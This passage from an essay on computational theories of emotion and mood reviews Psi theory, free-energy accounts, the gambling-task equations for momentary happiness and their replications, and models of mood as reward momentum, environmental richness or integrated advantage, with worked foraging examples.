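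The equations of Bach and colleagues show how the two can differ. Suppose a hungry forager is eating figs when a rival arrives that will strip the tree within a minute. If the rival is small, the forager usually wins such contests and its skill is 0.9. If the rival is large, its skill is 0.1. Everything else is the same in both cases, and the numbers are invented.

Each need works like a tank with a level between 0 and 1. If the food tank is at 0.2 and food has a weight of 1, the strength of the urge is

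urge = (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64

Urgency depends on the time left. With one minute remaining of a ten-minute period, it is

urgency = ((10 − 1) / 10)² = 0.81

If we ignore the other needs, arousal is the sum of the two minus 1, or 0.45, whichever rival has come. Dominance depends on skill and on general competence, which is the square root of skill times the level of the agent's need for competence. If that level is 0.8, the small rival gives

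general competence = √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85

dominance = 0.85 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.75

and the large rival gives

general competence = √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28

dominance = 0.28 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.62

Competence affects the remaining modulators too.

| Modulator | Small rival (anger) | Large rival (fear) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Negative | More negative |
| Arousal | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dominance | 0.75 | −0.62 |
| Resolution | Reduced by urgency | Reduced by urgency |
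| Focus | High | Lower |
| Securing rate | Low | Higher |

Valence is worse with the large rival because the model multiplies an expected loss by one minus the agent's skill, so losing the same figs counts nine times as much. The angry forager moves towards its rival, keeps to its goal and hardly looks around. The frightened one backs away, checks its surroundings often and gives up the meal more easily. These behaviours are close to the actions Oatley and Johnson-Laird gave for anger and anxiety.

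Nothing in the table covers blame, though. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, summarise a common view in psychology that anger requires three judgements: that something harms one's goals, that someone is responsible, and that one has at least some power over the situation. Dominance covers the third judgement, but without the second, a fallen branch that the forager could push aside might produce the same settings as the small rival.

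Bach and colleagues treat a configuration of modulators as an affective state. It becomes an emotion, such as anger, only when the agent's evaluation of the situation ties it to an object. Their modulators are also suited to describing moods, because each returns to a baseline over time.

The model has little empirical support. Bach and colleagues tested the 2019 version by labelling events in videos of actors, such as a success or a rejection, and checking that the model produced plausible changes of state. They acknowledge that this test cannot show that people work the same way. Psi theory in general has so many adjustable parameters that a good fit to someone's behaviour is weak evidence for it.

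### Valence and uncertainty in predictive accounts

Another group of theories treats the brain as a system for predicting its own sensations. Free energy, written F, is roughly a measure of how badly the brain's model fits sensory input. In these theories, organisms act and learn to keep F low.

Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli, in *Emotional Valence and the Free Energy Principle* (2013), defined valence as the rate at which F is falling:

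valence = −(change in F) / (time taken)

If F falls from 10 to 7 in an hour, valence is +3. If it rises from 2 to 3 in an hour, valence is −1, even though the model still fits far better than in the first case, because valence depends on how the fit is changing. Joffily and Coricelli also used the rate at which this change speeds up or slows down to distinguish states such as hope, fear, relief and disappointment.

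Valence then adjusts the learning rate. Suppose the season changes and the forager's harvests differ more from its expectations each day. F rises, valence becomes negative and α goes up, so the forager revises its expectations faster. As its expectations come to match the new season, F falls, valence becomes positive and α goes back down.

An animal can predict its surroundings well and still be badly off. In a dark, empty cave, for example, it would have few surprises but nothing to eat. Defenders of the free-energy approach reply that an organism's model includes the expectation of being fed and warm, so hunger strongly violates that expectation. This answers the objection only if evolution has built in the right expectations, and the theory then depends on them much as reinforcement learning depends on its rewards.

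James Clark, Stuart Watson and Karl Friston extended the approach to mood in 2018. They proposed that emotions reflect how certain the brain is about the consequences of its actions, and that mood is a standing expectation about that certainty. In their account, a person in a low mood expects the results of their actions to be hard to predict.

A standard formula from statistics shows how such an expectation can act as a setting. A learner who weighs evidence correctly uses

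α = u / (u + n)

where u is the uncertainty of its current estimate and n is how much it expects harvests to vary by chance, both measured as variances. With u = 4 and n = 1, α is 0.8, and a forager that expected 4 figs and finds 10 now expects 8.8. If it believes that harvests are mostly luck, with n = 16, α is 0.2 and the same find raises its expectation only to 5.2. Good fortune teaches this animal little, at every tree, which resembles the way some depressed people discount their successes. The effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. An animal that expected the orchard itself to keep changing should have a larger u, and so a higher α.

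In Clark, Watson and Friston's account, mood is therefore both a belief and a setting. Joffily and Coricelli instead treat valence as a signal that changes a setting. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, identifies emotions with the prediction error δ and leaves out settings. In this theory, joy is a positive error, distress a negative one, and fear an imagined negative one.

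### Guilt, shame and what an emotion is about

Guilt and shame are both unpleasant, both turn attention inward, and might well share every setting. But a person usually feels guilty about something they did and ashamed of how they appear. If these two different emotions do have the same settings, an emotion cannot be just its settings.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird reply that a complex emotion is a basic mode plus a judgement, and that only the judgements vary between cultures. Their example is remorse. Xavier promises to feed Yolande's cat while she is away, forgets, and finds the cat gone. He is in the sadness mode, as he could be after any loss. His sadness becomes remorse because he realises that Yolande will now see him as untrustworthy, which conflicts with his picture of himself. If he had made no promise, losing the cat might still have saddened him without causing remorse.

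Bach and colleagues treat guilt and shame similarly. Guilt arises from a gap between the position a person holds in a group and the position they think they deserve. Shame can arise when an event makes other people think less of the person. Neither definition includes arousal or focus.

Someone could defend the strong claim by saying that the settings do differ, perhaps because guilt makes people want to repair the damage and shame makes them want to hide. But what the emotions are about would then explain why their settings differ. Mitchell argues similarly in *Emotion and Attention* that fear, disgust and admiration direct attention differently because each evaluates its object differently. The objection therefore defeats the identity claim for emotions that have objects, but not the weaker claim.

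### Fatigue and drugs

A pattern of settings is not enough to define an emotion, because the same pattern can occur without the emotion. A tired person may have low arousal, coarse processing and little patience, just like a sad person, without being sad. A stimulant can give someone the fast heartbeat and narrowed attention of fear without making them afraid.

Fellous accepts this consequence for drugs of abuse, arguing that they change the emotional state because they directly change the pattern of neuromodulation. This is plausible when a drug makes someone euphoric or anxious, but less plausible when fatigue changes the pattern. Fellous also grants that some modulation is not emotional, as when the sight of water sharpens an animal's thirst. He therefore needs something besides the patterns themselves to decide which ones count as emotions.

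Another reply is to add settings until fatigue and sadness have different patterns. This would probably work, since a tired person recovers after sleep and can still enjoy good news. But if a theorist can add a setting whenever two states have the same pattern, no pair of states could ever show the definition to be wrong.

An emotion is better defined by its cause as well as its pattern of settings. Doctors distinguish fever, in which the body raises its own target temperature, from heatstroke, in which the body fails to keep cool, although a thermometer may show 40°C in both. Fear could likewise be a pattern of settings that the brain adopts because it has judged something dangerous. A drug that produced the same pattern without that judgment would then cause only an imitation of fear. The cause matters less in defining a mood, because we readily say that a drug has put someone in a low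 mood even if nothing in their life has gone badly.

### No uniform signature

If each emotion were one pattern of settings, we might expect it to leave a recognisable trace in the brain or body. Oatley and Johnson-Laird expected this of their basic modes, and cited a 1983 experiment by Paul Ekman and colleagues in which several emotions differed physiologically. But in 2018 Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 studies that measured bodily responses, such as heart rate, while people felt emotions in the laboratory. The average responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied considerably within each emotion.

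This counts heavily against Lövheim's cube, which assigns each emotion a single combination of chemicals, but less against Psi theory, whose modulators describe what a system does and leave open how it does it. Two brains could reach the same β with different mixtures of noradrenaline and dopamine. Evidence that several brain chemicals affect each setting makes such variation likely.

Other theorists do not expect each emotion to have a single pattern. Walsh's *Emotions as emergent properties* (2023) treats emotions as patterns that appear in the life of a complex system, and expects instances of anger to share only a family resemblance. Emotion words also differ between cultures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Foundations of Emotion* describes *song*, a feeling named by the Ifaluk people of Micronesia, which resembles anger in its moral reproach but involves no wish for revenge.

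If bodily measurements cannot identify the settings, researchers have to estimate them from behaviour, which also varies. One angry person may shout while another sulks. If their estimated settings differ, anyone who defines emotions as patterns of settings must either treat what most people call anger as two emotions or define anger by something the two people share, such as the belief that somebody has wronged them.

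## Does mood follow rewards or surprises about rewards?

In the second family of theories, which starts from the events that change a mood, mood tracks how well things are going compared with expectations. If this is right, someone who wins £2 after expecting £1 should feel better than someone who wins £2 after expecting almost £2. Researchers test this by having people gamble for small sums and asking them every few rounds how happy they are.

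### Happiness between gambles

Most later work copies an experiment by Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), reported in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment.

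The participants finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier for it. Their ratings averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance. In between, a typical rating differed from the one before by about 17 points. Rutledge and colleagues explained these swings with an equation:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ λ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ λ^(t−j) RPE(j)

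Each sum runs over every trial j from the first to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took that instead, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each of these affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less. (Rutledge and colleagues write it as γ, but it is not a discount factor, because it shrinks past events and not future rewards.)

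A gamble with equal chances of 20 points or 0 has an expected value of 10, so a win is a surprise of +10. At λ = 0.6, the win has 0.6³ = 0.216 of its original weight three trials later, and less than 1% after ten trials. The average fitted λ was 0.61, and the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

Whether happiness follows rewards or surprises depends on how w₂ compares with w₃. If the two weights are equal, the expectation cancels out:

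w × EV + w × (outcome − EV) = w × outcome

Happiness would then follow winnings alone. Suppose instead that w₂ is 0.2 and w₃ is 0.5, in points of happiness per point at stake. Winning 20 points from the gamble above adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 to happiness. Winning the same 20 points from a gamble on 20 or 16, which has an expected value of 18, adds only 0.2 × 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.6. Losing the first gamble lowers happiness by 3, even though the player loses no points.

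Rutledge and colleagues found that w₂ was smaller than w₃, so a higher expectation made the same outcome less pleasant, but w₂ was also above zero. In another experiment, they hid the outcomes of half the gambles, and people were happier after choosing a gamble with a good expected value even if they never learned the result.

Low expectations therefore reduce happiness before the outcome arrives and increase it afterwards. In the paper's example, an airline first warns passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a delay of one hour. If the alternative was no delay, passengers expected to lose three hours, so the actual delay is two hours shorter than expected. With the invented weights above, the effect is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = +0.4, which leaves passengers slightly happier than if there had been no warning and no delay.

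To check whether people were only reporting how much they had won, the researchers showed 22 people their running total throughout the task, even while they rated their happiness. The same pattern of weights appeared. The researchers also put a 30-choice version of the task into a free smartphone game, which 18,420 unpaid people played for points. When they divided the players into groups of 200, the surprise weight was reliably larger than the expected-value weight in 91 of the 92 groups. The pattern held even when they analysed only each player's first rating, before anyone could have formed a habit of answering.

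The brain data link this to the dopamine signals that carry prediction errors. Activity during the gambles in the ventral striatum, which receives many dopamine fibres, correlated with later happiness ratings. But a test of whether this activity accounted for the gambles' effect on happiness was not significant.

### Learning which car will win

Rutledge's gamblers knew the odds of every gamble, so they had nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. Before each race they saw how many points each car would earn them if it won, and these amounts changed at random. They had to work out from past results which car was more likely to win. In a stable task, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In a volatile task, the two cars swapped their chances of winning every 20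 races.

This design separates two kinds of surprise. Suppose a player believes the chosen car has a 0.8 chance of winning and would pay 50 points if it wins. If it wins, the surprise about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the surprise about the reward is 50 − 0.8 × 50 = 10. If the same car pays only 10 points, the surprise about winning is still 0.2, but the surprise about the reward falls to 2. Only the surprise about winning helps the player choose a car next time.

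Happiness followed the surprise about winning more closely than the surprise about the reward. The surprise about winning explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings in the stable task and 44% in the volatile one, compared with 38% and 39% for the surprise about the reward. The prizes clearly affected players' bets, so the difference did not arise because players ignored them.

Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what is relevant to learning, but this is less certain because a model that counted only recent wins and losses, with no expectations, explained happiness about as well. The screen also marked each win in green and crossed out each losing car in red, so players may simply have liked winning races.

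Second, happiness did not adapt to the task as learning did. The players' learning rate α rose from 0.16 in the stable task to 0.47 in the volatile one. If happiness used the same memory of past races, λ should have fallen in the volatile task, but it was 0.59 in the stable task and 0.63 in the volatile one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much do expectations add?

If mood follows surprises, a model that includes expectations should predict it better than a simple tally of good and bad outcomes. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, published their main analysis plan in advance and repeated the original gambling task with 50 people. The main results held up. The equation explained 54% of the variation, and surprises again weighed more than expected values. The average λ was higher, at 0.81, perhaps because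 their screen displayed total earnings for most of the task.

However, no model was clearly the best in a comparison of Rutledge's equation with eight alternatives. The equation best described 26% of the participants, while a model with outcomes alone best described 20%. The table compares the average share of variation that the two approaches explain.

| Task | Outcomes only | Outcomes and expectations |
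|---|---|---|
| Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, gambles | 43% | 50% |
| Blain and Rutledge, stable races | 57% | 58% |
| Blain and Rutledge, volatile races | 63% | 62% |

Including expectations improved the model's fit by at most seven percentage points, and did not improve it in the volatile races. Blain and Rutledge suggest that people cannot have strong expectations just after the odds have changed.

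In 2026, Carrillo and colleagues found even less evidence that expectations affect mood. Their volunteers each did at least one of three tasks: a lottery like Rutledge's, a general-knowledge quiz, and a set of puzzles in which every answer could be defended, so that the experimenters could decide in advance when to call an answer right. In all three, the best-fitting model included outcomes but not expectations. They suggest several possible reasons, though none fully satisfies them. They may have had too few participants, or the extra choice they inserted between each outcome and the mood rating may have affected the results. Asking for a rating after every trial may also have focused people on the latest result.

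The largest recent test, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected mood ratings from more than a thousand people in four gambling datasets. Surprises affected mood more than expected values did in every dataset. The equation, with an added term for steady change over time, explained 64% to 69% of the variation in mood ratings in the three non-clinical samples and 47% among patients with mood disorders.

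These percentages come from fitting the weights separately to each person, which inflates any model's apparent fit. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from their scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, the median share of variation explained was a little over 23%. Surprise probably affects how people feel during gambling tasks, but recent wins and losses account for most of the explained variation, and a large part of the total variation has other causes.

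### Early events and recent ones

In Rutledge's equation, people expect the average of the two amounts on the screen. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, proposed that people instead expect the average of everything they have received so far. If A(1) is the first outcome, A(2) the second and so on, the expectation on trial 4 is

E(4) = (A(1) + A(2) + A(3)) / 3

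This small change gives early events more influence. The first outcome is part of the expectation on trials 2, 3 and 4, but the third outcome is part of the expectation only on trial 4. At λ = 0.6, the total weight of the first outcome in the expectation term on trial 4 is

0.36 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3 = 0.99

while the second outcome has a weight of 0.63 and the third 0.33. A good start therefore raises mood for longer than equally good luck later on.

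Keren and colleagues compared this "primacy" model with the usual "recency" model on how well each predicted a person's next mood rating from their earlier ones. In a random version of the gambling task, the primacy model's median squared error was about 4% smaller. In a version with a block of good surprises, then a bad block, then another good one, it was 9% smaller. The advantage grew to 14% when a computer adjusted the size of the surprises to move each person's mood as far as possible. The primacy model also did better among adolescents, including those diagnosed with depression.

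The 4% advantage in the random task is small and barely statistically significant. The primacy model also keeps a surprise term in which recent trials count most. Keren and colleagues accept that they cannot simply say that early events matter more overall than recent ones. Their evidence all comes from one kind of gambling task lasting no more than 40 minutes, and the results might differ for a conversation or a working day.

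If their model is right, mood still follows surprises about rewards, but people's expectations come from their own history as well as from the current odds. The fruit forager from the first section would judge today's figs against everything it has found this season, and an animal whose season began well would be in a different mood from one that found the same fruit in the opposite order.

### Mood falls when nothing happens

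All these models imply that mood should stay constant, or drift back to its baseline, when nothing good or bad happens. Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023) found in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* that it falls. They first noticed this in 40 adults who stared at a cross on a screen before a gambling game. The participants' mood dropped by 22% of the scale in 9.7 minutes. The researchers then found the same decline in further groups, 28,482 people in all. Across the online groups, mood fell by about 1.9% of the scale per minute.

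The tests did not support several obvious explanations for the fall in mood. The fall was no steeper when people rated their mood more often or were told to expect a longer rest. Mood also fell when people had to press a button at the right moment and saw whether they had succeeded. It even fell during gambling with random outcomes, where the surprises averaged zero. Mood fell more slowly among players of a smartphone game, at about 0.9% a minute.

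The researchers also gave 450 people a seven-minute break to do whatever they liked. The activities people reported most often were thinking, reading the news and standing up. Their average mood was 65.7% of the scale before the break and 66.6% after it. So time alone does not lower mood, and something about being stuck with a dull task seems to cause the decline. Boredom scores from a questionnaire explained very little of the decline, although the questionnaire may not have measured boredom well.

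Jangraw and colleagues suggest that people expect a certain rate of reward from their surroundings, which a monotonous period falls short of. That expected rate resembles the average reward rate R in the theory of dopamine and vigour. If the forager is used to one piece of fruit a minute, each minute in a bare field is a small disappointment of −1, even though nothing bad has happened. Falling mood would then be a useful signal to do something else.

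This explanation attributes the decline to surprise, but nobody measured what the participants expected. It also predicts that the decline should slow as people get used to the dull task. Jangraw and colleagues instead fitted a straight line, though they expect it to fail eventually because the mood scale has a bottom. People with more symptoms of depression showed a slightly smaller decline, which fits the explanation fairly well, since they may have expected less from the start.

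Rutledge's participants grew richer without growing happier, but if mood tends to fall during any such task, their winnings may have offset the decline. Adding a term for time reduced the error in predicting smartphone players' last mood ratings by only about 3%, so the decline seems to matter less in an engaging game. It mattered more in Carrillo and colleagues' tasks. For 46% of people in the lottery and about 30% in the other two tasks, a straight line over time described mood at least as well as the best model based on outcomes did.

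### From minutes to days

Whether this applies to ordinary moods depends partly on how fast the effects of events fade. A win loses half of its effect in less than two trials at λ = 0.61, and in a little over three at λ = 0.81. That is a minute or so at most, which is closer to the length of a brief emotion than of a mood. For an event to keep half of its effect after 1,000 waking minutes, λ would have to be about 0.9993 per minute. Nobody has shown that the equation holds with such slow forgetting.

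A longer mood would instead show up mostly in the baseline, w₀. In Keren and colleagues' study, people's first mood ratings correlated with their scores on depression questionnaires at −0.62 in adolescents and −0.69 in adults, so people brought their longer-lasting moods into the experiment. The baseline that Wang and colleagues estimated was also lower in people with more depressive symptoms, though the correlation was only −0.17. But w₀ is a constant in the equation, so the model can estimate it but cannot explain why one person starts the day at 40 and another at 70.

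The weights might still reflect how a person tends to react to events over longer periods. Depression and anxiety usually occur together, so Wang and colleagues used questionnaires to separate the traits specific to each. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to surprises, and people with more anxiety-specific traits reacted slightly more. This may be why earlier studies, which did not separate the two, found normal reactions to surprise in depression. But the correlations were small, and the one for anxiety was significant in only one of three samples before the researchers combined them.

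Such weights are useful only if they stay similar when the same person takes the test again. In Carrillo and colleagues' two-week retest, the weight on outcomes was fairly stable, with correlations between sessions of 0.49 to 0.62. The forgetting factor λ, which should reflect whether someone's moods last, was unstable. Its correlations were about 0.2 in the quiz and the puzzles and not significant in the lottery. Blain and Rutledge had thought λ might be a stable trait because it was similar in their two tasks, but their participants did both tasks in one session. The fitted numbers were also no more stable than a plain average of each person's ratings.

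Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Blain and Rutledge cite a study in which students' emotions depended on whether their exam results were better or worse than they had predicted, which suggests that surprise matters for events people care about. Eldar and colleagues note that well-being also changes with sunshine and sports results, but such studies are correlational and rarely record what people expected. Carrillo and colleagues consider it an open question whether mood changes over minutes are related to patients' mood swings, which often last for weeks or months. To find out, researchers would need to record the same people's expectations and experiences over periods that long.

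## What is the use of tracking how rewards are changing?

If mood follows surprises, it records whether things have lately gone better or worse than the animal expected. Eldar and colleagues argue that this record speeds up learning when rewards in different places rise and fall together, or keep moving in one direction. In their theory, mood tracks the momentum of reward. Other researchers think mood estimates how rich the surroundings are, whether or not they are changing. An animal that has lived for a long time in a good place where nothing changes should be in a neutral mood if mood tracks momentum, and in a good mood if it tracks richness.

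### When every tree changes at once

After a wet spring, all the trees in a valley may carry more fruit. A forager that learns about each tree separately has to discover this again at every tree. Eldar and colleagues give it one extra number, its mood (m), and two updates to make after each harvest:

m ← m + α((r − v) − m)

v ← v + α(f·m + r − v)

The arrow means "becomes". The first update makes m a running average of recent prediction errors, r − v. The second is the ordinary learning rule with a bonus, f·m, added to the reward. The mood bias, f, sets how much mood shifts the perceived size of a reward. Both updates use the old values of m and v. The learning rates can differ, but here both are 0.2, and f is 1.

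Suppose the forager expects nothing, has a neutral mood of 0, and visits three new trees that each yield 10 pieces of fruit.

| Tree | Mood on arrival | New expectation with mood | New expectation without mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Third | 3.6 | 2.72 | 2 |

At the second tree, the forager treats 10 pieces as if they were 12, so its expectation becomes 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Its mood rises from 2 to 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, which makes the third harvest seem larger still, so each good surprise has more effect than the one before.

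The forager still expects 0 from a fourth tree, because mood affects what it learns from its next harvest and does not directly revise its other expectations. An animal that understood the weather could raise its expectations of every tree at once. Eldar and colleagues argue that this may not be feasible, because the animal doesn't know how many influences like the weather there are or which trees each one affects. For example, trees in the same valley may vary together more closely than trees in different valleys. Mood is an approximation that takes little computation. Because it gives most weight to recent visits, it mainly reflects trees that are close together in space and time, and it fades after the animal moves on.

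The approximation helps only if the trees' yields rise and fall together. Suppose the forager expects 4 pieces from a fig tree and 4 from a plum tree, and is right about the plums. If it finds 10 figs, its mood rises to 1.2. When the plum tree then yields its usual 4, the forager raises its expectation of plums to 4.24, although nothing about the plum tree has changed. Eldar and colleagues think that rewards may usually be linked. In people, for instance, success in gaining skills, wealth, status and partners tends to go together.

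In this theory, mood changes how large a reward seems, not the learning rate. The two effects are easy to confuse, because undervaluing rewards and learning slowly would both make a depressed person's choices respond less to rewards. Eldar and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which lower valuation of rewards explained this weaker response better than slower learning did. This supports a mood bias over a lower learning rate, at least in depression.

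### When change today predicts change tomorrow

Rewards can also trend upward or downward. When spring begins, fruit becomes more plentiful week by week, so a rise today makes a further rise tomorrow more likely. An ordinary learner's expectations lag behind such a trend. If a tree yields one more piece of fruit at every visit, a learner with α = 0.2 ends up expecting 5 pieces too few. At that point, each error of 5 raises its expectation by 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same amount as the yield increases, so the gap stays at 5.

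Mood halves this gap. Once the gap settles at some size g, the average of recent errors is also g, so m = g. The expectation must still rise by 1 at each visit:

0.2 × (f·g + g) = 1

With f = 1, g is 2.5. The forager's mood stays at 2.5 for as long as the harvests keep rising.

A learner with α = 0.4 and no mood would also be only 2.5 pieces behind, but it would react more to chance. Suppose the harvests vary randomly around the rising trend, with a standard deviation of 3 pieces. The learner's expectation then fluctuates by about 1 piece for the ordinary learner with α = 0.2, 1.25 for the learner with a mood, and 1.5 for the learner with α = 0.4. Mood is the better way to keep up here because it responds more to a run of errors in the same direction than to a single large error.

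In autumn the same mechanism works in reverse. As fruit becomes rarer, the forager's mood turns negative. Now and then it will still do better than expected. Suppose its mood is −2, it expects 3 pieces, and it finds 4. Without a mood it would raise its expectation to 3.2. With one, it lowers it:

3 + 0.2 × (−2 + 4 − 3) = 2.8

This makes sense if winter is coming, because one lucky find is a poor guide to next month. Eldar and colleagues suggest that the faster adjustment helps an animal change its behaviour in time, for example by hibernating.

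A derivation from probability theory supports the theory. It starts with an assumption about how the environment produces rewards, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how an ideal learner would estimate them. If the average yield of each tree drifts at random and separately from the others, the ideal learner uses something close to the ordinary rule from the first section. If the yield has a momentum that changes slowly, the ideal learner also has to estimate that momentum, which it does with a running average of prediction errors. Engineers track moving objects such as aircraft in much the same way, by estimating speed as well as position.

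The benefit disappears when rewards stop rising or falling. If a tree yields a steady 10 and the forager begins by expecting 0, its expectation passes 10 on the seventh visit, peaks at about 11.1 on the tenth, and then settles back toward 10. Without a mood, it would expect only 8.9 after ten visits, but it would never expect more than 10.

### Mood as an estimate of richness

Many decisions depend on how good the surroundings are, regardless of whether they are improving or worsening. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, define moods as lasting states that arise when good or bad experience in one situation changes an animal's threshold for responding to good or bad events in later ones. They propose that mood combines information about the recent environment and the animal's physical condition, and serves to allocate effort.

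A simple choice shows why such a threshold should depend on experience. A forager hears a rustle in a bush, which may be prey worth 5 units of energy or a predator that would cost it 20. If the probability of prey is p, going to look pays on average

5p − 20(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. An animal whose recent experience suggests that p is 0.9 should investigate, and one whose experience suggests 0.7 should stay away, although both heard the same sound. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* analyses decisions of this kind, in which an animal must approach or withdraw without knowing whether something will help or harm it. Two adjustable quantities are enough for good decisions in that analysis. They are the animal's expectation of a good outcome and its preparedness to act.

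Nettle and Bateson's account also has two dimensions, sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to threat. An anxious animal is highly sensitive to threats, and a depressed one responds weakly to rewards. The theory of Eldar and colleagues has only one number, m, so it can distinguish good moods from bad ones but not gloom from anxiety. Eldar and colleagues leave open whether an anxious mood could be a separate estimate of momentum in harmful events.

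*Modelling mood updating*, a simulation study, explicitly treats mood as an estimate of the current state. Its agent cannot see whether its environment is stressful and receives only signals of stress or pleasure, which it can amplify, attenuate or wait for. The agent's mood is its expectation about the environment. The study simulates depression, mania and anxiety by changing the agent's estimates of how likely the environment is to switch and how reliable the signals are. Such an agent infers whether conditions are bad, not whether they are getting worse.

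But poor conditions don't always call for caution. Although Nettle (2008) models low mood as a response to unfavourable circumstances that limits risk, he notes that severely underfed animals use more energy and are more willing to leave cover when predators are near. When food is very short, animals of many species also switch from steady food sources to more variable ones. This makes sense if the steady source would not keep the animal alive. If it needs 6 pieces of fruit to survive the night, a certain 5 is useless, while an even chance of 0 or 10 gives it a 50% chance of living. A low mood that always reduced risk-taking would therefore be fatal when food is that scarce, so richness alone cannot determine the best behaviour.

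### When to leave a tree

The clearest use for an estimate of richness is deciding when to leave a patch of food that becomes less productive as the animal eats. Under the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager does best to leave when its rate of food intake in the patch falls below the average rate for the surroundings, counting the time spent travelling.

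Suppose every tree yields 10 pieces of fruit in the first minute of picking, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the following minutes. The best time to leave a tree depends on how far apart the trees are.

| Walk between trees | Best time to spend at each tree | Average yield per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.8 |
| Half a minute | 2 minutes | 7.2 |

With a two-minute walk between trees, a forager that stays at each tree for three minutes collects 24 pieces in five minutes, or 4.8 a minute. A fourth minute would bring only 4 pieces, less than that average, so it should move on. If the trees are close together, it should leave after two minutes, even though a third would bring 6 pieces.

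The forager can compare its tree with a single number, the average yield, instead of with each of the other trees. This average is the quantity R that Niv and colleagues connected with the background level of dopamine. If a good mood is a high estimate of R, a cheerful forager should move faster and leave a tree sooner when its yield falls, while a gloomy one should stay with poor food because it expects little elsewhere.

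Such an estimate can go wrong because an animal learns about its surroundings only by trying them. Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, apply this problem to depression. Suppose a trip costs a forager 1 unit of energy and success brings 4. In a good orchard 60% of trips succeed, in a bad one 20% do, and the forager begins by thinking each equally likely. After three failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the orchard is good:

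0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.8³) = 0.11

The chance that the next trip succeeds is now about 24%, so the trip should bring in 0.98 units on average and use 1. The forager therefore stays at home. In a good orchard, about one forager in sixteen fails on its first three trips. Such a forager would have gained 1.4 units per trip by continuing, but it won't find this out because it makes no more trips. The result resembles depression, even though the forager's reasoning is correct. A forager that also counted the value of information would persist for longer, but a long enough run of bad luck would stop it too.

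### Mood as a running sum of advantages

*A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (Bennett, Davidson and Niv, 2022) starts from the advantage of each of the agent's actions, which is the action's value minus the average value of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each. If figs are worth 10, plums are worth 4, and the forager chooses each half of the time, the average is 7. Choosing figs then has an advantage of +3 and choosing plums −3.

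Mood, in this model, is a leaky sum of advantages, in which older actions count for less:

m ← λm + advantage

The forgetting factor λ works as it does in Rutledge and colleagues' equation for happiness. With λ = 0.5, three fig harvests in a row raise the forager's mood from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25.

They derive this from a method for training artificial learners that also bears the name momentum. Some agents learn by adjusting their tendencies to act directly, without first learning the value of each option. After each action, such an agent takes a small step

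step = α × advantage × d

where d is the direction that would make the action just taken more likely. An action better than average becomes more likely, and a worse one less likely. Any single step may reflect luck, so engineers often have the agent move by a decaying sum of its recent steps. Steps in a consistent direction then build up, as a ball gathers speed downhill, while steps that disagree cancel out.

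The full method has to store one number for every tendency the agent can adjust, which would be a great deal for a brain. Mood offers an approximation with a single number. If the last three directions were all about the same, the sum of the steps (leaving out α) is

λ² × advantage₁ × d + λ × advantage₂ × d + advantage₃ × d = m × d

so the agent can use its mood to scale its latest step and needs no separate memory for each tendency. When recent directions differ, the approximation becomes rougher. An irritable driver may take a bad morning out on a perfectly good route home.

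The two theories therefore use "momentum" differently. Eldar and colleagues mean a trend in the environment, such as harvests rising or falling, whereas Bennett, Davidson and Niv mean a property of the learning process. In the second theory, mood can be useful even in an unchanging orchard, while the animal is still learning what to do there.

The models also differ when an animal learns what it could have had. Suppose a forager expects 4 pieces from either tree, chooses the figs and finds 10, and then sees that the plum tree held 16. Its prediction error is +6, which should improve its mood. But the two trees held 13 on average, so the advantage of its choice was −3, which should worsen its mood. Bennett, Davidson and Niv use this to explain why people feel worse when they see that another choice would have given them more.

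It also explains why people tend to regret a bad result more when they have departed from their habits. If the forager chooses figs, worth 10, nine times out of ten, and plums, worth 4, the rest of the time, the average is 9.4, and a visit to the plums has an advantage of 4 − 9.4 = −5.4. If it visits the plums nine times out of ten, the average is 4.6, and the same visit has an advantage of 4 − 4.6 = −0.6.

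By definition, advantages average zero across an agent's usual choices. An animal that has learned the values correctly should therefore have a neutral mood on average, however rich its orchard. A downpour that improves every tree equally gives no action an advantage over the others, so it should improve the animal's mood only until its estimate of the average catches up.

### Level and trend

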